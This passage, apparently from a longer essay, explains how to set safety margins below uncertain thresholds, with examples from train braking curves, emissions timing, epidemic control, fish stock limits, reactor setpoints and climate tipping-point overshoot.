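The European Train Control System (ETCS) can brake a train if the driver does not. Its on-board computer works backwards from the place where the train has to stop or slow down. According to *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU's railway agency (ERA), the computer first calculates how fast the train could be going at each point and still stop in time with its emergency brake. This gives a curve of speed against distance that ends at the stopping place and whose shape depends on the train's brakes and the slope of the track.

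Several times a second, the computer calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake came on now. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the calculation includes the distance the train covers in the meantime. It also allows for errors in the measured speed and for the train to keep accelerating at first. If the train would need all the available distance to stop, the computer applies the emergency brake without waiting for the driver.

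Speed has a larger effect here than in the tank. A train travelling at 40 metres a second (144 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 0.8 metres a second every second, needs 1,000 metres to stop. If the brakes do nothing for the first five seconds, it needs another 200 metres. At half the speed, it needs 250 metres to brake and 100 metres for the delay. Halving the speed cuts the total stopping distance by about 70%, because the train covers less ground each second and also needs fewer seconds to stop.

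Before the system takes over, its display shows the driver when to brake and then shows a falling permitted speed. A warning sounds if the train exceeds that speed. On some trains the computer can also apply the ordinary brake, because frequent emergency braking damages trains and track. ERA contrasts this with older systems that react only once a train has passed a red signal, and compares those to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

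The curve assumes a deceleration that the train can guarantee, which is lower than its normal performance. For dry rails, engineers estimate how much braking varies and choose a deceleration that the train will reach with a given confidence. Braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model, so they apply a separate reduction based on field tests. If the train in the example could guarantee only 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.8 m/s², the computer would have to brake about 330 metres earlier.

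That approach is right when the limit is in a known place and passing it could cause a collision, but it has drawbacks. Marek, Myslivec and Drápal (2020) argue in *Modell der ETCS-Bremskurven* that the calculations don't account enough for how a train is already braking. They think this seriously hampers operations and may reduce how many trains a line can carry. The guarantee also depends on correct assumptions about the rails, and wrong ones may have been part of the problem at Talerddig.

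### Driving within sight

A driver cannot know whether a fallen tree lies around the next bend or the road is clear for a hundred kilometres. A common traffic rule requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Suppose a driver takes one second to react, and braking then slows the car by 5 metres per second each second. The car needs 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h and 120 metres from 108 km/h. In fog that hides everything beyond 60 metres, the driver should therefore go no faster than 72 km/h. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the limit falls to about 59 km/h.

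The driver can follow this rule without estimating how likely an obstacle is. The overrun stays shorter than the stretch that is visibly safe, so a stationary obstacle always comes into view in time. An animal that runs into the road can still cause a crash. The rule makes the driver go more slowly, but a faster reaction or better brakes allow a higher speed.

The rule works only for people who can see ahead. An operator who cannot examine the tank wall above the waterline could not fill the tank at all under the rule. If a probe could show that the next 6 centimetres were sound, the operator could safely fill the tank at up to 1.2 centimetres a minute, because at that rate the water rises exactly 6 centimetres after the order to close the original ten-minute valve.

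### The latest start for cutting emissions

Some brakes take decades to apply fully. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit. The brake in its model is the transition from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The renewable share starts at 14% and rises by 2 percentage points a year in a moderate transition, which takes 43 years to complete, or by 5 points a year in a fast one, which takes about 17. The paper also includes an overnight transition as an upper bound.

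The table shows the latest starting years for a limit of 2 degrees, without any later removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

| Speed of the transition | 50% chance of staying below 2 °C | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Overnight | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The overrun is the carbon emitted between the start of the transition and its completion. If the transition started in 2025 and finished overnight, total emissions since 2015 would be 109 billion tonnes of carbon. The fast transition would bring the total to 183 billion tonnes and the moderate one to 335 billion, so their overruns would be 74 and 226 billion tonnes. For a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees, the world could emit 424 billion tonnes after 2015. The moderate transition's overrun would use more than half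 of that.

A faster brake allows a later start, but the gain shrinks as speed increases. Going from 2 points a year to 5 makes the latest start ten years later, while going from 5 points to an overnight transition adds only about six. Requiring a 95% chance of success instead of 67% makes the latest start 13 years earlier at every speed. Because the limit is fixed and the eventual warming is uncertain, a planner who wants to be almost sure of success has to prepare for more warming than expected. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide later in the century would move the latest start for a moderate transition, at a 67% chance of success, from 2035 to 2042.

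For a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, the moderate transition had to start by 2018, the fast one by 2027 and an overnight one by 2034. Even the moderate transition would have been much faster than earlier change, since the renewable share had risen by less than half a percentage point between 2005 and 2015. The dates assume that emissions grow by 1% a year until the transition begins, so anyone using them today would need to update them with actual emissions since 2015.

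### A week late in an epidemic

In an epidemic, much shorter delays can matter. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2021) examines when a government should restrict contact between people if it can do so for only a limited time. It uses a simple standard model in which everyone is susceptible, infectious or recovered. In the main example, which roughly matches COVID-19, each infected person at first infects three others and is infectious for two weeks on average. Without restrictions, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak.

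The best possible 28-day intervention reduces the peak to less than 15%. It first holds the number of infected people steady and then stops transmission completely. No government could control contact so precisely, but a fixed level of restrictions for 28 days works almost as well if the timing is right. If the same intervention starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no intervention.

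Small errors mattered little in the tank, but a week is a large error here because the best time to start falls while infections are growing rapidly. Early in this epidemic, infections multiply by about 2.7 every week. By the time a late intervention begins, they have already peaked.

Starting a week early also does harm, though less. The government uses up its 28 days of restrictions too soon, and a large second wave follows when they end. That wave is smaller and slower than the first would have been without restrictions, because some people have already had the disease. It also comes later, which leaves time to expand hospitals or correct the policy. Even a perfectly timed intervention produces a second wave as high as the first, so in this model a government that sees no second wave after its restrictions end has started too late.

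The case for acting early would be weaker if the restrictions were very harmful. Morris and colleagues judge a policy by the height of the peak, and they account for social and economic harm only by limiting how long restrictions can last. They also assume that the government knows exactly how the disease spreads and gets only the timing wrong, whereas a real government would make other errors too.

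They propose slowing the epidemic from the beginning to limit the damage from bad timing. A mild, permanent measure that reduces transmission by a quarter adds little to a perfectly timed intervention, but it makes a late one much less damaging. With that measure in place, infections initially multiply by about 1.9 a week instead of 2.7, so a government that acts a week late faces fewer infections.

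## How large the margin should be

So far the operator has either known exactly where the seam is or had very little idea. More often, the operator has an estimate with a stated error. Suppose an engineer examines the tank and estimates that the seam is at 80 centimetres, with a standard deviation σ of 5 centimetres. If the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), there is about a two-thirds chance that the seam is between 75 and 85 centimetres and about a 95% chance that it is between 70 and 90. The operator has to decide how far below 80 to stop. The valve again closes instantly here; with a slow valve, the overrun must be added to each of the margins that follow.

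### When the harm grows with the miss

Suppose that the wall leaks above the seam instead of splitting, and that nobody notices until later. Each centimetre by which the water stops short of the seam adds an early cost of 1, and each centimetre by which it rises above the seam adds a late cost of 19.

Planning to fill one centimetre higher saves the early cost if the seam is above that level, which has a probability of p, and adds the late cost if it is below. The extra centimetre is worthwhile as long as p × early cost is greater than (1 − p) × late cost. The operator should therefore stop where

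p = late cost / (late cost + early cost)

With costs of 19 and 1, p is 95%. If the error is normally distributed, that means stopping 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate, at about 72 centimetres. Retailers use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order when they don't know how many they will sell.

| Late cost / early cost | Best probability of staying safe | Margin with a normal error |
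|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 3 | 75% | 0.67σ |
| 9 | 90% | 1.28σ |
| 19 | 95% | 1.645σ |
| 99 | 99% | 2.33σ |

By the same rule, anyone who insists on being 95% sure is acting as if a late error were 19 times as bad as an early one, whether or not they have compared the two.

An error in the gauge has the same effect as an error in the estimate of the seam. If the gauge also has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 centimetres. It is less than 10 because the two errors often partly cancel.

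### When any miss is a catastrophe

Now suppose again that the wall splits, so that any crossing causes the same loss. Call this fixed loss D and the value of each centimetre of water b. One more centimetre brings b and raises the expected loss by f(x) × D, where f(x) is the probability per centimetre that the seam lies at that height. The operator should stop where

b = f(x) × D

This is nearly the same as the earlier rule, which used the hazard rate, because water this far below the estimate has almost certainly not passed the seam.

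The best margin, measured in standard deviations, depends only on D/(bσ), the loss divided by the value of one standard deviation of water. If the loss is worth 500 centimetres of water, this ratio is 100. For a normally distributed error, the best margin is then 2.7σ, so the operator should stop at about 66 centimetres. If the loss is ten times as large, the margin widens only to 3.5σ, and the operator should stop at about 63 centimetres.

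The answer changes if large errors are more common than the bell curve implies. A standard example of such a heavy-tailed distribution is Student's t with two degrees of freedom. It looks much like the bell curve in the middle, but its probabilities fall far more slowly towards the edges.

| D/(bσ) | Margin with a normal error | Margin with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7σ | 1.6σ |
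| 100 | 2.7σ | 4.4σ |
| 1,000 | 3.5σ | 9.9σ |
| 10,000 | 4.1σ | 21.5σ |

The two columns agree for small losses. At a ratio of 1,000, the operator with the heavy-tailed error should stop at about 30 centimetres instead of 63. At 10,000, the margin exceeds the 80 centimetres below the estimated seam, so the operator should leave the tank empty until someone finds a better way to locate the seam.

Under a normal error, widening the margin from 3σ to 4σ makes a seam at that height 33 times less likely, so a small step back offsets a much larger loss. With the heavy tail, the same step only halves the probability, so the operator has to step back a long way. For the losses in the table, misjudging the loss by a factor of ten changes the margin by at most about one standard deviation if the operator assumes a normal error. An operator who wrongly assumes a normal error and leaves a margin of 3.5σ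 expects to cross the threshold about once in 3,700 times, but with the heavy tail would cross it about once in 27.

Measurement errors commonly have heavy tails. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined stated error. If the stated errors were right and normal, 95% of the results would be below 1.96. The actual 95% cutoff was 2.5 for the properties of stable particles, 3.5 in medicine and 4.0 in nuclear physics. It was 9.0 when laboratories measured the same thing without knowing what answer to expect. In that group, 12% of pairs differed by more than five times their combined stated error, which should happen to fewer than one pair in a million. Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions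 from nuclear physics*, found a similar heavy tail in 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles.

Stated errors don't account for causes that nobody has thought of. Bailey gives the example of a particle collider where physicists did not know for years that electric currents leaking from a nearby railway were disturbing their measurements. Estimates of thresholds have no comparable record, because people rarely find out where a threshold was. But a threshold that nobody has reached is probably harder to estimate than a quantity that several laboratories can measure. It is therefore worth checking how far off similar estimates have been before refining the estimate of the loss.

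### Limits for fish stocks

For fish stocks, the danger lies below. If too few adults are left to spawn, the stock may no longer replace itself. ICES, the intergovernmental body that advises on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, gives many stocks a limit for the total weight of spawning fish, called Blim. Nobody can weigh the fish in the sea, so ICES also sets a higher, precautionary level:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

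Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated weight, so a σ of 0.2 means an error of roughly 20%. The margin is a multiple because errors in estimating fish stocks tend to grow with the stock. Magnusson explains in *Bpa*, a page of software documentation, that comparing the current estimate with Bpa shows whether people can be at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim.

With σ at 0.2, Bpa is 1.39 times Blim. For cod near the Faroe Islands, ICES (2025) gives a limit (Blim) of 17,803 tonnes and a precautionary level (Bpa) of 24,739 tonnes. For northern hake, ICES uses a smaller σ, 0.147, so Bpa is only 1.27 times Blim.

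The 95% figure is reliable only if σ is. In its advice on a whiting stock, ICES (2025) describes a σ of 0.2 as a default setting. If the true σ were 0.4, a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa would have only a 79% chance of being above Blim.

The formula also leaves out any error in Blim. For the Faroese cod, Blim is the lowest spawning stock on record, from 1992. Like the water level of 60 centimetres, that level was safe at the time, and the real threshold may be much lower. For some stocks, the threshold could also be higher than Blim. Lordan, Orio and colleagues (2022) report in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)* that the Allee effect, in which fish reproduce less well when there are few of them, may be more important than scientists had thought. The workshop could not agree on a new way to set Blim.

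In the United States, federal guidelines allow at most a 50% chance of overfishing. Fishery managers estimate the largest catch that would not count as overfishing, and then set the limit below that estimate. If the estimate has a σ of 0.36 and the managers accept a 40% chance of overfishing, the limit is 91% of the estimated catch. By the cost-ratio rule, they are treating a tonne too many as 1.5 times as bad as a tonne too few, whereas the 5% chance that ICES accepts implies a ratio of 19. Part of the gap makes sense because the two limits guard against different harms. Managers can make up for one year's excessive catch in the next, but a stock that no longer replaces itself may take decades to recover.

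These margins allow for errors in measurement, but slow responses and political choices can also use them up. Northeast Arctic cod has a Blim of 220,000 tonnes and a Bpa of 460,000. According to Norway's Institute of Marine Research, scientists overestimated the stock in recent years while too few young fish were joining it. A rule that limited changes in the catch limit to 20% a year then kept fishing well above its target for several years, and the stock fell below Bpa. In 2025 the stock was still declining but remained above Blim, and the Institute of Marine Research (2025) noted that the year's catch limit was higher than scientists had advised. To allow for slow responses, ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* recommended in 2024 that scientists include the delay between advice and management when they calculate limits on fishing pressure.

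### The northern cod

In the 1980s, Canadian scientists badly overestimated the stock of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, partly because trawlers could still make large catches from the dense shoals that remained. If managers set the annual catch at 20% of the estimated stock and the actual stock is half that size, the catch is 40% of the actual stock.

In the late 1980s the catch limit was about 240,000 tonnes, according to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*. A revised assessment in 1989 pointed to a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government lowered the limit in stages. According to ABC News' *Canada ends cod moratorium in Newfoundland after more than 30 years*, the limit was still 120,000 tonnes in February 1992. The government closed the fishery a few months later.

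With a normal error and a σ of 0.2, an assessment would be at least double the true value about once in 3,800 times. It is much more likely that σ was larger or that the error had a heavy tail. The scientists also used similar data and methods from year to year, so a new assessment could easily repeat the old mistake. A margin for random error does not cover an error that recurs every year in the same direction.

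The government meant the moratorium to last two years, but it lasted 32. In 2023, government scientists announced that they had used new modelling to reclassify the stock as outside the "critical zone", where they recommend keeping catches as low as possible. The government reopened the commercial fishery the next year with a limit of 18,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, 2024). The conservation group Oceans North objected in *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024) that the stock was "still far from healthy".

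Two years later, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) reported that the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since the moratorium. The government raised the limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the limit in the late 1980s, and put the total harvest rate at 12%. The results so far support the decision to reopen, though the evidence again consists of estimates of the stock. If the older model was too pessimistic, the government may have kept catches lower than necessary for some years before 2023. The cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence are still in the critical zone, and no commercial fishery for them will open before 2029.

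### Planetary boundaries

Some scientists place the limit without weighing costs. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries framework, which sets a boundary for each of several environmental pressures at the safe end of an estimated zone of uncertainty. In the 2015 version, the zone for carbon dioxide runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The concentration is now above 420, which is past the boundary but inside the zone, so the world has not necessarily crossed a threshold.

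This resembles the operator who stops at 40 because they are sure the seam lies between 40 and 60. If the loss would be enormous and the threshold cannot lie outside the zone, there is no need to estimate the loss precisely. But if the threshold could lie below the zone, the boundary is less safe than it looks, and the heavy-tail problem returns. If the zone is wider than the evidence justifies, the boundary includes extra caution that readers cannot see.

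### When to shut down a reactor

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading reaches a chosen value, the setpoint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) cites the rule that the shutdown must correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. Engineers choose the setpoint by working backwards from that limit, with separate allowances for delay and instrument error.

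Suppose a temperature must stay below 350 degrees and can rise by 2 degrees a second for five seconds before the shutdown takes effect. The shutdown must then begin by 340 degrees, which engineers call the analytical limit. If the instrument may read up to 4 degrees too low, the setpoint can be at most 336 degrees. In a review of one reactor design, the NRC notes that the accident analyses assume both the setpoints and the delays before the reactor trips.

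The instruments also drift between calibrations. An earlier staff draft of the guide, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), therefore distinguishes the setpoint, which is fixed, from the value at which the shutdown actually begins, which varies and can't be known exactly. Engineers estimate the variation from a limited number of tests, and a small sample may make an instrument look more precise than it is. Under the NRC's 95/95 criterion, they must be 95% confident that their allowance covers at least 95% of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed and only those in one direction matter, a very large sample requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, while a sample of ten readings requires about 2.9 times the sample's standard deviation. Where there is too little data even for that, the 2021 guide calls for a bounding estimate with a documented basis.

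Here too, a wider margin causes more needless shutdowns, because it puts the setpoint closer to normal operation. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the draft allowed only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. If the error is normally distributed, that requires a margin of 1.96σ, compared with 1.645σ for a 5% chance.

### When margins pile up

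Reasonable allowances can add up to an excessive margin. Suppose four people each estimate one part of a problem, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Each adds 1.645 centimetres to be 95% sure, for a total margin of 6.6 centimetres. But the standard deviation of the combined error is only 2 centimetres, so 3.3 centimetres would have been enough for 95%. With the larger margin, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20. By the cost-ratio rule, the group is acting as if a late error were about 2,000 times as bad as an early one, although nobody chose that figure.

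Simple addition is right if the errors move together. The NRC's 2021 guide describes a long-running discussion about an instrument that may drift by 0.25% in six months but is calibrated only every 24 months. If it always drifts in the same direction, the allowance should be four times 0.25%, or 1%. If each six-month drift is independent, taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5%.

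Statistical methods can remove some of the excess margin. *Application of statistical combination of uncertainties to the Three Mile Island* used them on one of the limits that trigger a reactor shutdown there, the limit on power relative to coolant flow. This limit could rise from 1.08 to 1.1, which left more room for normal operation and made needless shutdowns less likely.

Construction engineers have been stacking margins for longer. They traditionally use a safety factor, the strength of a structure divided by the load they expect it to carry. If one engineer overstates the load by 20%, another understates the strength by 20%, and a building code then requires a factor of 1.5, the true factor is 2.25. According to Galambos, such factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. But engineers rarely learn from experience when a factor is too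 high. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know how much spare strength those structures have.

Critics of this approach want engineers to calculate the probability of failure instead. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so a single safety factor has little meaning by itself. In probabilistic design, each specialist gives a best estimate and a spread without adding a private margin. The designer combines these estimates and chooses one margin to suit the stakes.

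Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both methods. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But most applications are too uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Bailey's results support them on this point, because a calculation based on stated errors misses causes that nobody has listed.

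But this does not justify every inherited safety factor, since a factor can be far too large even when it also has to cover the unlisted dangers. A larger factor also does not protect against every mistake. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that the greatest risk to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction, and that focusing too much on safety factors hides this risk. At Buncefield, working instruments would have stopped the petrol, but a lower alarm setting would not have, because the gauge had stuck and the shut-off switch did not work.

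The piling up is easier to control if people write down their best estimates and allowances separately. In the example with four people, the operator would then see that the margin is 6.6 centimetres and that 3.3 is enough to cover the known errors. The operator could then decide whether the other 3.3 is a sensible reserve against unknown errors or wasted space in the tank.

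## After the threshold: hidden damage and reversible overshoot

So far, the operator has known at once when the water passed the seam. Now suppose that the seam cracks silently when the water rises above it, and that the tank bursts later, perhaps after years. The operator can no longer tell from an intact tank whether the water is still below the seam. But the operator can also now lower the water before the tank bursts, which may reduce the damage or, in some systems, prevent it altogether.

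### The chance that harm is already on its way

In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner can raise or lower the level at any time. If the level passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, with the same chance each year until it arrives. The planner doesn't know that the catastrophe has been triggered until then. The damage depends on the level when the catastrophe arrives, not on the highest level ever reached.

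While the level stays constant, the legacy (the chance that past steps have already set off the harm) falls with each year that passes without a burst. Suppose the water rose quickly to a level with a 20% prior chance of cracking the seam, and a cracked tank has a 10% chance of bursting each year. Out of 1,000 such tanks, 200 crack and 800 stay sound. After ten years, about 70 of the cracked tanks and all 800 sound ones are still standing, so the legacy of a surviving tank is 70/870, or 8%. After twenty years it is 24/824, or 3%.

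In general, if the prior chance is P and harm arrives with probability α a year, the legacy after t quiet years is

π = P(1 − α)^t / [1 − P + P(1 − α)^t]

| Chance of arrival per year | Legacy at first | After 10 quiet years | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 13% |

Ten years without visible damage are strong evidence against a harm that usually appears within a decade, but weak evidence against one that takes a century to appear.

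The legacy depends on when the level rose as well as on how far. It is 20% if the operator filled the tank to this level yesterday, but only 3% if the operator did so twenty years ago. Liski and Salanié likewise point out that a rapid recent increase in greenhouse gases leaves a higher legacy than an equal increase long ago.

### Adding the legacy to the stopping rule

When harm shows at once, the planner stops where the gain from the next step equals the hazard rate times the loss. With a delay, the planner has to consider two possibilities. If past steps have set off nothing, the next step might. If harm is already on its way, the next step cannot set it off again, but it can make the damage worse. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who has only been raising the level should stop where

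g(x) = α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π) × h(x) × D(x) + π × D′(x)]

Here g(x) is the gain from a slightly higher level, h(x) the hazard rate, D(x) the damage if harm arrives at level x, and D′(x) the extra damage from one more unit. The fraction α/(α + δ), where δ is the planner's yearly discount rate, discounts the damage because it lies in the future. At an arrival rate α of 10% and a discount rate δ of 3%, a future loss counts for 10/13, or 77%, of the same loss today.

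This reduces to the earlier rule when the legacy is zero and there is no delay. With a legacy of 1, the hazard rate drops out and only the extra damage matters, as in models where the catastrophe is inevitable.

To apply the rule to the tank, suppose each centimetre of water earns a steady income while it stays in the tank, and is worth 1 in total if it stays for ever. A burst loses the water and causes flood damage of 60, whatever the level. When a crack showed at once, the best level was 20 cm. With the delay, an operator who fills the tank quickly should stop at 35 cm. The chance that the tank eventually bursts rises from 20% to 35%, but the operator can expect some years of income from the water first. Liski and Salanié (2019) call this living on "borrowed time" in an earlier draft, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*.

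An operator who has filled the tank so slowly that the legacy is close to zero should stop sooner, at 30, because they can be nearly sure that the tank is sound and have more to lose by cracking it.

### When to carry on and when to retreat

Whether a high legacy calls for more or less caution depends on how much a retreat would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare two levels, which we can call E and D. The planner would stop at E if sure that nothing had been set off so far, and would aim for D if sure that harm was on its way.

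Their first theorem covers cases where D is higher than E because the damage depends little on the level when harm arrives. A planner who starts low should only raise the level, and should stop somewhere from E to D. The higher the legacy at the stopping point, the higher that level is. The tank with fixed flood damage is one example. Draining it would give up income without reducing the damage from a flood, so an operator who was sure that the seam had cracked should fill the tank to the top and collect the income while it lasts. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism.

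The second theorem covers cases where D is lower than E. If the legacy is high enough, the planner should retreat first and advance again later. Suppose the flood damage is now 1 for each centimetre of water in the tank when it bursts, and the previous shift has just filled the tank to 50. The legacy is 50%, so the tank has a 5% chance of bursting in the next year. Each centimetre of water kept in the tank that year earns 0.03 but adds 0.05 to the expected flood damage, so the operator should empty the tank if draining and refilling are quick and free.

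The legacy falls as quiet years pass and reaches 30% after about eight. At that point the yearly income from a centimetre of water matches the expected damage, and the operator should refill the tank to 50, but no higher, because E is 39 in this tank and the water has already been above that. An operator who had never gone above 39 would settle at 39. In the second theorem, the legacy affects how far and how long the planner retreats, but not where the level settles.

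Liski and Salanié also apply the model to an epidemic that could overwhelm the health system at some unknown number of infections. If the planner gives most weight to economic activity, infections rise and then level off, and in their example a higher initial legacy leads to a higher final number. If the planner gives most weight to preventing deaths and inherits 230 infections, the best policy is to start with a complete lockdown and relax it as time passes without a collapse. Infections then climb back to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher.

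Someone who orders a halt or a retreat can therefore plan from the start to lift it, even without expecting any new research. The waiting time depends on how quickly harm would appear if it were coming. They can also work out in advance how many years without visible harm would be enough, which makes it harder to extend the halt out of habit or end it out of impatience.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they interpret as a belief that the legacy was high. But this explanation fits their theorems only loosely. In the first theorem, a planner with a low legacy stops the growth in infections sooner but never reduces them. In the second, strict lockdowns go with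 a high legacy, not a low one. The countries may simply have disagreed about how well lockdowns work.

### Where the model may mislead

The constant arrival rate simplifies the mathematics, but it implies that harm is as likely in the first year after the crossing as in the fiftieth. Many real delays have a minimum length. If a cracked tank always stood for at least thirty years, the legacy would still be 20% after ten quiet years, rather than 8%.

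The planner in the model also knows the arrival rate. If the rate were instead equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year, the legacy after twenty quiet years would be about 11% instead of 3%, because the harm may just be slow to arrive. For a threshold that nobody has crossed before, the arrival rate may be as hard to estimate as the threshold itself.

In the model, lowering the water level reduces the damage from a burst but doesn't delay or prevent it, because a cracked tank is as likely to burst when nearly empty as when full. If high water is what makes a cracked tank burst, quiet years at a low level are much weaker evidence that the seam is sound, and the operator should be slower to refill the tank. But draining it would then do more good than the model implies.

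*Inertia Risk*, by Crépin and Nævdal (2020), models delay differently. The planner controls one variable, which slowly moves a second, and the catastrophe happens when the second passes an unknown threshold. In the tank example, high water would slowly soak into the wall, which would fail at some unknown degree of dampness. If the wall is intact, its present dampness is safe, so there is no legacy. But holding the water level steady is not safe, because the wall may keep getting wetter. An operator who drains the tank in time can prevent the failure.

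| | Harm shows at once | Liski and Salanié | Crépin and Nævdal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm so far | The threshold is higher | The threshold may already lie behind | The slow variable has not reached its threshold |
| Holding the level | Safe | Safe unless harm is already on its way | May still lead to harm |
| Lowering the level | No benefit | Reduces the damage | Can prevent the harm |

In many standard models, a catastrophe is certain either to happen eventually or never to happen. Crépin and Nævdal find that when the system has inertia, the probability of catastrophe can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the best policy can depend on the path taken so far. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), their simplified model shares features with the climate, lakes, coral reefs and grasslands. A planner most needs to know whether the harm can still be stopped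 after the threshold is crossed.

### How far and for how long

Some systems can cross a threshold and still recover. An overshoot is a temporary stay above the threshold that ends before the harm becomes permanent. Just above the threshold, the system's old resting state no longer exists, but the system drifts away from it only slowly at first. If the level comes back down soon enough, the system can return to that state.

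Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, work out how soon is soon enough. They consider a level that rises smoothly to a peak and falls again. Near the threshold, many different systems follow the same equation:

dy/dt = a(M − rt² + by²)

Here y is the system's distance from its state at the threshold, t is the time before or after the peak, and M is the greatest excess over the threshold. The number r measures how sharply the level rises and falls, and the term by² represents self-reinforcing feedback. The constants a and b depend on the system.

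The level is above the threshold as long as rt² is smaller than M, which gives a total time of T = 2√(M/r). On the borderline between recovery and collapse, the system follows the straight line y = aMt. Putting this line into the equation shows that r must equal a²bM², and so

M × T² = 4/(a²b)

The right-hand side is fixed for a given system, and an overshoot is safe if M × T² is smaller than this number. If the time above the threshold doubles, the tolerable excess falls to a quarter, but if the excess doubles, the tolerable time falls by only about 30%.

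Researchers can estimate the limit without knowing a and b, from how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. (They also use the speed of recovery as an early-warning signal.) Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, write the rule as

M / (threshold − final level) < 16 × (recovery time / time above threshold)²

where the recovery time is measured at the final level. Suppose that a system has a threshold at 4 degrees of warming and a recovery time of 50 years, and that the temperature eventually returns to 1.5 degrees. If it spends 200 years above the threshold, the excess can be as large as 2.5 degrees. If it spends 400 years there, the limit is about 0.6 degrees.

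The law holds approximately when the overshoot is small and the level changes slowly compared with the system. It also assumes that nothing else disturbs the system. With random disturbances, a system can tip even if the level never reaches the threshold, so the law no longer sharply separates safe paths from unsafe ones.

### Fast and slow parts of the climate

The 2021 study tested the law on simple models of four parts of the climate system, and the simulated limits agreed well with it. One model represents the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north, with an assumed threshold of 4 degrees of warming. In one simulation, the circulation collapsed after warming peaked 1 degree above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 degrees. In another, warming peaked 2 degrees above the threshold but settled in 1,150 years, and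 the circulation recovered.

The Amazon rainforest and the Indian monsoon respond much faster, so in their models an overshoot is safe only for decades or even years. The best temperature path for one part of the climate can therefore be the wrong one for another. When warming peaked at 3.5 degrees and took 350 years to return to 1.5 degrees, the model's ice cap was destroyed but the forest survived. The opposite happened when warming peaked at 5 degrees and took 120 years to return. The results differ because ice has a low threshold and responds slowly, while the forest has a higher threshold and responds quickly. Fast systems therefore limit the safe peak temperature, and slow ones limit the safe long-term temperature.

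*The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, a review by Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), gives these estimates:

| Part of the climate system | Threshold, best estimate and range | Time to tip, best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | 10 years |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years |
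| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years |

The review's estimate for the Atlantic circulation raises doubts about one of the 2021 study's most reassuring results, that the circulation survived a peak of 6 degrees if the temperature settled at 1.5 degrees within 1,200 years. The study assumed a collapse would take centuries, but the review's best estimate is 50 years, with a range of 15 to 300. The tolerable excess grows with the square of the recovery time, so a system that recovers four times as fast can tolerate only a sixteenth of the excess over the same period.

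Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2024), in *ESD Ideas*, combined the overshoot law with similar estimates for many parts of the climate. If warming settled above 4 degrees, fourteen of them would tip. If it stayed above 1.5 degrees for 100 years, just three of the fourteen would. If it stayed there for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 degrees, all fourteen might avoid tipping. Because better data do not exist yet, the calculation assumes that these parts of the climate differ only in speed in how they respond near their thresholds.

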